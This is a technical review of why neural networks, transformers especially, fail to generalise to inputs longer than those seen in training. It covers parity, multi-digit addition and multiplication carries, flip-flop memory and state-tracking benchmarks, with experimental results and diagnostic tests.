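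Zhang and colleagues' transformers got 99 per cent of final arrangements right after 32 rearrangements, the training length. If each step had stayed equally reliable, they would have scored almost 99 per cent after 48, but they scored 22 per cent. The team's best recurrent design also fell below the score predicted this way, though only on much longer sequences. It scored 97 per cent after 256 rearrangements, which predicts about 95 per cent after 512, but it scored 56 per cent. Its steps must have become less reliable on the longest sequences in at least some of the runs.

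Parity needs a different formula because two wrong flips cancel out. If each of *n* steps is independently right with probability *p*, the final answer is right with probability (1 + (2*p* − 1)ⁿ)/2. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, this is 91 per cent after 100 steps and 57 per cent after 1,000, and it approaches 50 per cent as the number of steps grows.

When a model writes out its steps, researchers can directly test the assumption that its error rate per step is constant. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to write the running parity as a scratchpad and measured accuracy at each step. On strings longer than those in training, the models often got even the early steps wrong, although they did well on the same steps in short strings. Accumulated errors cannot explain this, since the fifth step of a 40-bit string requires the same calculation as the fifth step of a 20-bit string.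 The researchers conclude that the models were not attending to the right part of the longer input.

They found a different pattern in a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model, which they had fine-tuned with worked examples in the prompt and tested on parity written as a story about coin flips. Its error rate stayed roughly constant from step to step, as it would for a correct but noisy procedure. A third pattern is possible if attention becomes diluted. The error rate per step would then rise slowly with length, and the line on the graph would curve downwards without a sudden break.

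### Changing something other than length

The *n* in this calculation is the number of steps that matter, which may differ from the number of tokens. Tests that hold the length fixed can separate the two. For example, varying the number of ones in 30-bit strings exposed the counting shortcut in parity. In the S5 version that Zhang and colleagues used, every operation either swaps two objects or leaves all five in place, so changing the proportion of swaps would vary the number of state changes at a fixed length. Flip-flop tasks, in which a model recalls the last value written to memory, allow a similar test that varies the gap since the last write.

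Testing rare inputs with a regular structure is just as important, as the Neural GPU shows. The model writes its whole input into a grid of numbers and applies the same local update repeatedly, more times for longer inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors in addition or multiplication at 2,000 bits, the longest their software could comfortably handle. By the standards described so far, it appeared to have learned the general rule.

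A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested such models on sums with long carries. Adding 1 to 999,999, for example, passes a carry through six digits. In random binary sums, the probability that a carry travels *k* places is 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for 20 places, so random tests almost never include a long carry. The models got more than 99 per cent of long random sums right, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places. In decimal addition, where long carries are rarer still, most became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than six places.

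Adding long carries to the training data did not solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, and the resulting models usually handled carries of 20 places but not 30. Although the Neural GPU had reached a length factor of 100 in digits, it had barely gone beyond its training data in the distance a carry travels.

Price and colleagues then trained a decimal addition model from 1,121 random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each model's error rate passed 50 per cent. For 94 per cent of the models, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5 per cent lasted to at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. The team estimated, by rough extrapolation, that finding a model that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs.

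One model that multiplied random 100-digit numbers with an error below 1 per cent could also multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. A model of this kind got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits wrong when they were padded with zeros. Models trained with different random seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several models could remove those errors, but not the failures on long carries, which all the models shared.

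*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) defines two measures of length generalisation. Probabilistic length generalisation is the greatest number of digits at which a model makes no errors on ten random pairs of numbers. Robust length generalisation also requires correct answers on every pair of numbers that repeat a single digit, such as 7777 and 3333. For the Neural GPU on binary addition, the paper reports a probabilistic figure of at least 2,000 digits and a robust figure of at most 20. On binary multiplication, the robust figure is at most 8.

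Their own model learned from step-by-step records of a correct procedure. It added numbers of up to 3,850 binary digits without error on both kinds of input, at which point the computer ran out of memory. Two details of the test weaken this result. Ten random pairs are a small sample, since a model that fails on a quarter of random inputs would still pass about 6 per cent of the time. The training data also included short numbers made of one repeated digit, so the structured test was a longer version of examples the model had been trained on. Long carries followed by an irregular pattern would have been a more independent check. Papazov and colleagues also point out that no general method can establish that two programs of this kind behave identically on all inputs. Tests can expose a shortcut, but passing them only makes it more likely that the model has learned the general rule.

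### Examining the model's internals

Examining a model's internals can help when several explanations fit the same scores. Probing and patching, which Li and colleagues used on permutation tracking, show what information a model holds and uses. A simpler check is to switch off one component of the trained model and test it again. As *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* notes, this shows whether the trained model relies on the component, but not how a model trained without it would perform.

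*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores that show whether an attention head selects tokens by position or by content. The method swaps two tokens in the input and compares the attention before and after. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the token in third place and 0.1 to the token in seventh place. If third place still receives 0.9 after the swap, the head is selecting by position. If the 0.9 moves with the token to seventh place, the head is selecting by content.

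The positional score is the cosine similarity between the two weights before the swap and the two weights after it. The symbolic score is the same similarity, but with the original weights in reverse order. In the example, a head that follows position has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.22. Both scores are averages over many swaps, and swaps between tokens that receive very different amounts of attention count more.

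The team trained 12-layer transformers with one head per layer on two tasks that require following a chain of references. In the number task, each number is how many places to go back. In the letter task, each token is a pair of symbols, and its second letter identifies the next pair to find. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed both kinds.

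The researchers then lengthened the inputs with irrelevant tokens. The letter model stayed above 90 per cent up to 850 tokens, 53 times its training length, while the number model barely generalised. Their mathematical analysis suggests why. In the positional mechanism they study, the gap between the highest attention score and the next highest is at most 2π²/*n*² on an input of *n* tokens. Making the input ten times longer cuts this limit to a hundredth, so the correct token becomes hard to pick out. In a content-based head, the gap need not shrink as the input grows.

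The scores can therefore indicate a likely failure before anyone runs a long test, but they measure only where a head attends. A head that counts ones by attending evenly to the whole string has high scores of both kinds, because swapping two equal weights changes nothing. That model fails because its table is missing an entry, which the scores cannot detect. Models with many heads per layer are also harder to interpret, since several heads may share one computation.

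### Matching symptoms to causes

The causes in this table can occur together, so a single confirming test may not be enough.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy follows *p*ⁿ, with no bend at the training length | A sound procedure with a small, constant error rate | Measure accuracy at each step; the error rate should be the same at every step and input length |
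| Accuracy is near perfect up to about the training length, then drops suddenly | A shortcut, untrained positions or too few learned rounds of computation | Add filler tokens without adding steps, then add steps without adding tokens |
| Early steps are right on short inputs but wrong on long ones | Attention selects the wrong tokens on long inputs | Compare the same step across input lengths; compute positional and symbolic scores |
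| Accuracy falls at a fixed length when the share of ones changes | Counting, with answers learned only for familiar counts | Plot accuracy against the number of ones |
| Accuracy declines smoothly but faster than *p*ⁿ | Diluted attention | Add irrelevant tokens and measure the attention weight on the relevant one |
| Long random inputs succeed but regular ones fail | A procedure that covers only common cases, such as short carries | Vary the carry length while the number of digits stays fixed |
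| Some seeds are near perfect and others are at chance | The training data allow more than one procedure | Train more seeds, report each score and compare the models' internals |
| Accuracy on long inputs is above chance but well below perfect | Correlations between the input's contents and the answer | Train a control model on inputs with their order shuffled |

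## What has gone wrong in arithmetic

Addition repeats the same steps in every place. The model pairs the digits with the same place value, adds them and any incoming carry, and carries 1 to the next place if the total is 10 or more.

How far a carry travels depends on the digits. In 2413502 + 5321406 = 7734908, no pair of digits adds up to 10 or more, so each digit of the answer depends on two input digits, and a model could work out all seven at once. In 9999999 + 1 = 10000000, the units produce a carry, and six more nines pass it along until it becomes the leading 1. Changing the added 1 to a 0 changes every digit of the answer. A model that writes from left to right has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit.

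When two numbers are added, an incoming carry passes through a place only if the two digits there sum to exactly 9. With a smaller sum the carry stops there, and a larger sum produces a carry with or without an incoming one. One random pair of digits in ten sums to 9, so each extra place makes a chain ten times rarer. Fewer than half a per cent of random 100-digit sums contain a carry that passes through four or more consecutive places. A model that can follow carries through only three places could therefore score above 99 per cent on random sums of that length.

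Multiplication demands more. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the work for column *k* as

*s*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ over all *i* + *j* = *k*

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units. The answer's digit is the last digit of *s*ₖ plus the incoming carry, and the remaining digits of that total are the next carry. For 57 × 68, the units column is 7 × 8 = 56, which gives 6 and carries 5. The tens column is 7 × 6 + 5 × 8 = 82, plus 5 makes 87, which gives 7 and carries 8. The last column is 5 × 6 = 30, plus 8 makes 38, and the answer is 3,876.

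Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers gives *n*² products of single digits, with up to *n* of them in one column. The carries grow too. Adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1, but multiplying 9999 by 9999 produces a carry of 35. The largest column total, including the carry, is 350 for four-digit numbers and 440 for five-digit numbers. A model that had learned a separate response to each total would encounter new totals on longer numbers, just as the parity table is given new counts.

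### The record up to 2023

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, to add numbers. With 1,000 training examples in ordinary notation, it got no five-digit sums right. When they marked each digit's place, so that 832 became 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0, accuracy was close to 100 per cent for numbers of up to 15 digits. The markers made it easy to match digits with the same place value.

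The models did not learn a rule that worked at every length. After training on numbers of up to 15 digits, models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters all scored zero at 20 digits. When they were trained on up to 50 digits and tested at 60, only 1.2 times as long, they scored 86, 44 and 99 per cent respectively. The scores were also unstable, and a different seed for generating the training data could move accuracy on longer numbers by 20 to 40 percentage points. For a 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits and tested at 60, increasing the training set from 100,000 examples to 10 million made no clear difference.

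In one error on a 60-digit problem, that model wrote the place markers correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, skipped ten places to 10e27, and then continued correctly to the end. The place it skipped to was among those in its training data.

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 5 digits. Some models used absolute position encodings, based on position numbers, and others relative ones, based on the distance between tokens. All of them had perfect accuracy at the training lengths. The table gives their percentage accuracy on longer numbers, averaged over three seeds.

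| Model | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions, best score of four designs | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative positions, 6 layers | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |
| Relative positions, 10 layers | 98.9 | 74.6 | 47.3 | 0.4 |
| Relative positions, 6 layers with shared weights | 92.1 | 70.6 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Relative positions, 10 layers with shared weights | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 18.2 |

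A model with absolute position encodings has to learn addition separately for each digit place, so training on five-digit numbers doesn't teach it to add the sixth digit. The learning curves fit this explanation, since the model learned each digit of the answer independently, while models with relative position encodings learned all but the first and last digits together.

The absolute models still failed on longer numbers when Jelassi and colleagues trained them on addition without carries, where 99 and 35 give 24, so carries do not explain the difference between the absolute and relative models. When the task was to give only the last two digits of a sum, which kept the answer's length fixed, an absolute model got 73 per cent right at 10 digits. Carries did affect the relative models at the limit of their range. In one that got 57 per cent of 20-digit sums right, almost all the errors were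 in sums with at least three carries, two of them in neighbouring places. Usually only a few digits were wrong, mostly the highest ones.

The models could barely multiply numbers longer than those in training. After training on products of 5-digit and 3-digit numbers, no model got any right when the first number had 6 digits. When the second number had one or two digits, the best scores with a 6-digit first number were 12 and 17 per cent respectively, and every model scored zero with a 7-digit first number. Even models with relative positions learned products one output digit at a time, as models with absolute positions had learned sums. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports similar learning curves for 5-digit numbers multiplied by a single digit. Jelassi and colleagues therefore see learning several digits together as a key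 condition for length generalisation. They achieved length generalisation in multiplication by adding a few long examples to the training data.

Later in 2023, *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, by Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, also attributed the failure to reliance on position. Models trained in the usual way on 10-digit sums failed on longer ones, but modified versions worked at 12 digits.

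### Fragments recalled from training

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, proposed that models use a different shortcut, recalling pieces of calculations from their training data and joining them. They drew each problem as a computation graph, with a node for every intermediate value and arrows leading to it from the values that produce it. For 7 × 49, one node holds 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a written 3 and a carried 6. Another holds 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carried 6 makes 34, so the answer is 343. The depth of the graph is the length of the longest chain of steps from the input.

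GPT-4, tested without examples, correctly multiplied two 3-digit numbers 59 per cent of the time. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for two 4-digit numbers at 4 per cent. The result is dated, since GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and it isn't a test of length generalisation, because GPT-4's training data are not public.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but did badly on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it to write out the steps, and when they continued training for 60 passes through the question-and-answer data, which cost $50,000.

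To look for recalled fragments, the team took each value in a model's written calculation, together with all the steps leading to it, and counted how often that fragment occurred in the training data. Fragments from correctly answered problems occurred there much more often than those from wrongly answered ones. This is a correlation, and frequent fragments may also be easier to compute. The team also tested products of 4-digit and 2-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data in that experiment. Of the correct final answers, 82 per cent came after written steps that contained an error, which is hard to explain if the model follows its own steps.

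Some digits are also easy to get right without doing the whole calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends largely on their first digits. Dziri and colleagues confirmed that the models had learned both patterns, which helps explain why a wrong answer often looks nearly right.

### Problem size and length

Arbuzov and colleagues object that the GPT-4 result reflects the size of the computation, not the length of the text. Going from 3-digit to 4-digit numbers adds only two digits to the question but raises the number of single-digit products from 9 to 16. They also point out that a fixed error rate per step cannot explain both scores. If independent errors in 9 products left 59 per cent of answers right, 16 products would leave 39 per cent. Accuracy would fall to 4 per cent only with about 55 products.

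The objection is sound for that comparison, so we can infer little from the fall about long texts that need only a few difficult steps. But multiplying longer numbers takes more steps, so the distinction doesn't help someone who needs correct products. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that reliability remains hard to achieve in such cases.

A growing number of steps does not explain the other failures either. When Jelassi and colleagues tested models on multiplication by a single digit, a sixth digit in the other number added just one product, yet accuracy fell from 100 to at most 12 per cent. In addition without carries, a sixth digit adds one independent calculation, and the models with absolute position embeddings failed there too. These models had learned something specific to the lengths in their training data.

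### Results since 2023

Several methods now extend addition to much longer numbers, as Zhou and colleagues and Papazov and colleagues showed. In multiplication, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) describes models that were trained to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by 2-digit numbers, and then worked on numbers of 100 digits or more. They used the method of *Position Coupling* (2024), which builds place value into the position encoding. But because the second number always has two digits, the work grows in proportion to the length of the first number, not with its square. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further by changing the layout of the calculation so that 321 parameters can represent a multiplication rule for any length.

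Without such changes, models still fail at lengths missing from training. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained small transformers to write out the steps of all four operations. Several runs reached 100 per cent on addition and subtraction at familiar lengths, but accuracy was zero on 4-digit numbers, which were missing from training. Multiplication was poor even at familiar lengths. The models got the single-digit products right but failed to add as many as nine partial results in one step.

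### Carries guessed from the next digit

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) identified a shortcut for carries in Mistral, Gemma and Llama-3, language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mistral and Gemma write the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum first, so they have to anticipate the carry from the tens. According to the paper, the models look only one place ahead. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so they certainly carry. In 147 + 255, they sum to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units, which the shortcut ignores, and the model has to guess.

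The team tested this on five sets of 100 sums. Mistral and Gemma did well when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, but made many errors in the hundreds digit when the tens digits summed to 9. These errors occurred even in sums with no carry at all, such as 256 + 142 = 398. A model that only had trouble with carrying should do well on those sums, so the result is good evidence for the shortcut. Probes gave similar evidence. While Gemma and Mistral were producing the hundreds digit, a simple classifier could recover the answer's units digit from their internal values less than 24 per cent of the time.

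Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the shortcut should get 97.4 per cent of hundreds digits right, close to most of the observed scores (94.6 to 98.0 per cent). The match is looser than it looks, because their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 has a probability of one in ten, which lowers the prediction to 95 per cent.

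The shortcut becomes less reliable as more numbers are added together. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, so a column sum of 28 could carry either 2 or 3. For random digits, three in ten column sums are ambiguous in this way. Accuracy fell steeply as the count rose from 2 numbers to 11, including for Llama-3, which represents three digits as a single token.

Accuracy would also fall as the numbers got longer. If a model guessed wrongly in 5 per cent of places, independently, it would get about 36 per cent of random 20-digit sums right. Its accuracy would follow *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the accuracy per place and *n* is the number of places, as it would for a sound procedure with occasional mistakes. Distinguishing the two would require a test that varies the digit sums at a fixed length, like the one by Baeumel and colleagues.

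### Why training misses the carry

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits and studied the order in which the models learned the digits of the sum. Unlike a pupil, who would master the units first, the models learned the highest digit first and worked downwards, even when they had to write the answer starting from the units.

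The researchers trace this order to correlations in the data. The leading digit of one number helps predict the leading digit of the answer. No single input digit helps predict the answer's lower digits, because the other numbers make every result equally likely. A single digit becomes useful there once the model can partly predict the carry out of that column. In a sum of two numbers, for example, if one digit is 7 and the column does not carry, the answer's digit must be 7, 8 or 9.

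Two interventions supported this explanation. When the team replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, the models did no better than guessing on the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Because the random labels might have disrupted training, the team also tried keeping the correct answers but not training the model on the thousands digit. Error on the lower three digits again stayed at about 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. The study did not test longer numbers, but a procedure built downward from a fixed top place has no obvious way to extend to numbers with a new top place.

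Models learning multiplication have trouble with the middle digits of the answer. Bai and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on products of two 4-digit numbers. With ordinary training, the models got less than 1 per cent of answers right, although about 81 per cent of individual digits were correct. A 12-layer model did no better. The models learned the digits at the two ends, but never the fourth to seventh digits from the right. When Bai and colleagues swapped single input digits, the models' scores for the middle digits did not respond properly to the input digits they depend on.

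The same small network could do the task with different training. It reached 100 per cent accuracy when researchers first trained it with written-out steps and then gradually removed them. Its first layer paired up digits and stored their products at earlier positions, where the second layer could collect them. Another version trained on the ordinary examples reached 99 per cent when it also had to predict the running total for each column, including the carry. The ordinary model therefore had the capacity for the task but had learned only a partial solution.

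A change of format can have a similar effect. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on 4-digit multiplication without written steps. Putting a space between digits raised accuracy from 1 per cent in a single run to 78, 80 and 89 per cent in three runs. They suggest that each space gives the model a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one.

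The team then looked for the carry at those positions. They took pairs of problems that had different carries but nearly always the same column sum, and copied the internal state at one space from one problem to the other. For a middle column, this changed the digit to the one that the other carry would give in up to 84 per cent of cases. For some other columns, the model first assembled the carry at a neighbouring position, and copying a single state had less effect. The test can't distinguish the carry itself from the column total that includes it, but it shows that the model used the copied state to choose the digit. Most of the remaining errors were off by one, as they would be if the carry were slightly wrong.

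Bai et al. and Satariyan et al. each tested their models on numbers of the same length as those used in training. Their results explain how a model can fail to learn the carry even when the lengths match, but they don't show whether the repaired models could multiply 5-digit numbers.

Such a mechanism has also been harder to find in a general language model. *Addition in Four Movements*, a 2025 probing study of Llama-3, cautions that its probes show what information is present, not whether the model uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) altered a language model's internal values during addition in two ways, but neither intervention supported a simple account of how the model computes carries. The model's written reasoning, however, had a clear effect. One version got 19 per cent of the answers right when given two-thirds of its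 own reasoning, and 89 per cent when given all of it.

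## What has gone wrong in state tracking

The carry in addition is a small state-tracking problem, because each column either overwrites a single bit or passes it on unchanged. The flip-flop task reduces this kind of memory to its simplest form, and transformers make mistakes on it too.

### Remembering one bit

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained models on strings that alternate between instructions and bits. A write instruction stores the bit that follows it, an ignore instruction has no effect, and after a read instruction the model must output the stored bit. For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the right answer is 0. A two-layer transformer can represent a perfect solution, which finds the most recent write and copies its bit.

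Each training string had 512 tokens, or 256 instructions. About 80 per cent of the instructions were ignores, and the rest were split evenly between writes and reads. The test strings were the same length, but the sparse ones were 98 per cent ignores and the dense ones 10 per cent.

Changing the mix of instructions changes how far back the model has to look. For a read with at least 100 instructions before it, the probability that none of the last 100 was a write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, in the training strings and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, in the sparse strings. In dense strings, the relevant write is usually close by, but the model has to pick it out from more than a hundred others.

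Transformers that appeared perfect on new strings from the training distribution made scattered errors on both kinds of test string. The error rate varied greatly between seeds, and even between checkpoints of the same run. A one-layer LSTM trained with a twentieth of the data and steps made no errors in any of 100 runs.

Liu and colleagues suggest two causes for these errors, diluted attention and attention that settles firmly on the wrong write. In a simplified one-layer model, they proved that even attention restricted to a single token can pick the wrong one unless the weights satisfy an exact condition, which training may not reach. Untrained positions can't explain the errors, because every string had the same length. Looking only at recent tokens can't explain them either. A model that did this would guess whenever the last write was far away, but the transformers got most of those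 cases right, and they also failed on dense strings, where the write was near.

To find a remedy, the team trained 10,625 transformers, with at least 25 runs for each setting. One method, attention sharpening, adds a penalty during training when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. This cut errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them, and some sharpened heads attended mostly to an early write that later writes had replaced. Larger networks and more data of the same kind helped much less. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings worked best by a wide margin, and 6 of 25 models trained this way made no detected errors. A transformer can therefore learn the task when the training data cover the rare cases, but it then no longer has to extrapolate to them.

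### Fifteen tasks and five architectures

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues made the first broad survey of how different architectures handle inputs longer than those in training. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with inputs of 1 to 40 tokens, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 tokens, up to 12.5 times the longest training input.

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the memory they require. Regular tasks, such as parity, need only a fixed number of states. Context-free tasks need a stack, a store that grows with the input but gives access only to the top item. Reversing a string is one example, since the last symbol stored is the first one needed. Context-sensitive tasks need a tape that the machine can read and write at any point. Examples are copying a string twice and adding two binary numbers written one after the other.

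Delétang and colleagues counted an architecture as passing a task if its best run got at least 90 per cent of output tokens right, averaged over the longer test lengths. The table shows how many tasks each architecture passed. The stack and tape networks are recurrent networks with a stack or tape added as memory.

| Architecture | Regular (4 tasks) | Context-free (4 tasks) | Context-sensitive (7 tasks) |
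|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stack network | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tape network | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recurrent designs mostly follow the hierarchy, but the transformer does not. The one regular task it passed requires only comparing the first and last symbols. Its best run on parity scored 52.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50, while all four recurrent designs scored 100.

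The transformer did somewhat better at tracking a position on a ring of five places, where each input is a step forward, a step back or a pause. It scored 61.9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its first-layer attention averaged over the tokens, which gives the proportion of each kind of step rather than the count. As inputs got longer, the internal values for the five possible answers moved closer together until later layers could no longer separate them.

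Delétang and colleagues suspect that position encodings cause most of the transformer failures, because long inputs produce encoding values that did not occur in training. On string reversal, the first layer's outputs resembled those from training at length 50 but looked completely different at length 150. This explanation does not work for parity, which doesn't depend on the order of the input. The team tried five options for position encoding, including none, but no transformer scored above 52.0 per cent.

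Each score is the best over ten seeds and several settings, so the scores are generous. The transformer's best score on sorting symbols from a five-letter alphabet was 91.9 per cent, but its average was 35.7 per cent. The tape network's best score on binary addition was 100 per cent, and its average was 74.3 per cent. The survey therefore shows which architectures can learn a task in a way that extends to longer inputs, but it is much weaker evidence about a typical run. Its negative results are stronger because none of many runs succeeded. Adding layers or training data generally did not raise the transformer's scores.

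### Four levels of state tracking

A flip-flop, parity and S5 all have a fixed number of states, so the Chomsky hierarchy puts them in the same class. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to divide that class into four levels, each corresponding to a kind of assignment in a computer program. It also introduces a benchmark, StateBench, to test these levels.

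| Level | Assignment | What the model must do | Related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a variable once | Find any assignment to the variable | Checking whether a symbol has appeared |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite it with a new value | Find the latest assignment | Flip-flop |
| Soluble (or solvable) | Increment it, with wraparound | Add up the changes since the last fixed value | Parity, modular addition |
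| General finite | Swap it with another variable | Follow values as they move between variables | S5 |

The benchmark derives all four versions of a problem from one sequence of swaps and overwrites. Suppose *a* is 4, *b* is 2, and the program swaps them. The overwrite version assigns 2 to *a* and 4 to *b* directly. The increment version, in which numbers wrap around at 10, adds 8 to *a* and 2 to *b*. The set-once version assigns both variables their initial values again. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same pattern of assignments, so a difference in scores should come from the kind of update. Each problem comes with one correct final state and four wrong ones, so random guessing would score 20 per cent in a multiple-choice test.

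The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the longest training length. They compared transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model whose state is a matrix. At each step, Gated DeltaNet partly erases what the matrix holds under one key and writes a new value there. In the standard version, an update can shrink a stored component to zero but not reverse its sign, while an extended version also allows sign reversals. Hybrid models combine Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers.

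| Model | Set once and overwrite | Increment | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position encoding | Learned, but worse as soon as sequences exceed 256 assignments | Fails on longer sequences | Not fully learned even at the training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary encoding | Learned, and holds up to about 10 times the training length | Fails on longer sequences | Not fully learned even at the training lengths |
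| Gated DeltaNet, standard | Perfect up to 64,000 | Perfect up to 64,000 | Learned, but worse as soon as sequences exceed 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended | Perfect up to 64,000 | Perfect up to 64,000 | Learned, and holds up to about 10 times the training length |
| Hybrids | Near-perfect up to 64,000 | Near-perfect up to 64,000 | Further with extended layers than with standard ones |

The set-once results are the most informative about transformers. Every assignment to a variable repeats the same value, so a model needs to find only one of them. A single attention head can in principle detect whether an item has appeared anywhere in the input. The models learned the task at the training lengths but could not do it reliably on much longer sequences. Limited computational power may explain the failure on swaps, but not this one. The overwrite results also agree with the flip-flop experiments,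 in models about 14 times larger.

No architecture came close to 64,000 assignments on swaps. The extended Gated DeltaNet can in theory track any finite set of states, so its failure beyond about ten times the training length must come from what it learned. The standard version's success on increments surprised the researchers, because an earlier proof had ruled out parity for models of this type. That proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the researchers constructed a version that tracks parity using rounding errors, though they did not show that the trained models work this way.

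Within the swap problems, accuracy fell as sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result, increased. Median sensitivity was 0.08 for set-once and overwrite problems, 0.76 for increments and 0.75 for swaps. CruxEval, a test of how well models understand Python code, has many programs at both extremes of sensitivity, so the harder levels are relevant to real code.

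The error bars in these experiments are Wilson intervals, which account for the limited number of test items but not for variation between training seeds. Large gaps, such as the one between 256 and 64,000 assignments, are unlikely to depend on the seed. Smaller differences, such as those between the ranges of two hybrids, could well change if the team repeated the training.

### Why studies of parity disagree

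Some studies report that transformers learn parity perfectly at the training lengths and fail only on longer strings, while others report that they cannot learn it even at the training lengths. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the labels, the correct answers used in training. Each bit can be labeled with the parity so far, or the string can have a single label at the end. The model does not read running labels back as it would a scratchpad, so they only affect how training adjusts its weights.

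In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared training with running labels to training with only the final label. They trained and tested each four-layer transformer on strings of a single length, from 8 to 256 bits. With running labels, 15 of 18 runs reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy, and the other three stayed at chance. With only the final label, accuracy was 66 per cent at 8 bits and 50 per cent at every greater length. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, and training covered about 1.5 million examples, so the model saw each string roughly 6,000 times. If 66 per cent is the average of three runs, one perfect run and two at chance would produce it.

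The final label is hard to learn from because a partial solution doesn't improve accuracy. In random strings, the parity of all the bits is independent of any group of bits that leaves out even one, so a model that correctly combines 29 of 30 bits still does no better than guessing. Running labels let the model start with easier cases, since the first label equals the first bit, the second depends on two bits, and so on.

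He and colleagues also trained models on a parity task, which was to say whether the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects is odd or even. With only the final answer as a label, accuracy stayed between 46 and 51 per cent even after 120,000 training steps. When the models received the full arrangement as a label after every rearrangement, they learned to tell odd from even in 21 of 27 runs on sequences of 16 to 128 rearrangements.

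*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) also supports this in theory, by proving a strict separation between learning parity with and without intermediate answers. The proof covers a somewhat different case, in which the model must find which bits matter and receives the correct earlier steps as input during training.

The labels do not have to cover every step. In their earlier study of automata, Liu and colleagues revealed each state with a fixed probability on sequences of length 100. Transformers kept their accuracy on parity when fewer states were revealed, but got much worse on S5. The LSTM did better with missing labels. Even a few labels at random positions will sometimes fall early in a string, where parity depends on only a few bits.

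Some transformers learn parity from final answers alone, so labels don't explain every result. The 30-bit models of Anil and colleagues learned it this way, but they had already been trained on text. Delétang and colleagues trained from scratch, drawing 128 million strings in total with lengths from 1 to 40, and report near-optimal training performance on all their tasks. Very short strings can help in the same way as early running labels, since a model can solve them first, but they are not always enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues included 2-bit strings in their much smaller training sets, and their transformers still failed once the maximum length reached 20 bits.

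*State Propagation Also Satisfies* (Li and Lu, 2026) describes a case where running labels solved the training problem but not the failure on longer inputs. The table compares these results.

| Labels | Study | Training strings | Transformer accuracy at the training lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | He and colleagues | One length per model, 8 to 256 bits | At least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs |
| Running | Liu and colleagues, automata study | 100 bits | Above 99% in the best of 20 runs |
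| Running | Li and Lu | 16 bits | 97.6% of positions |
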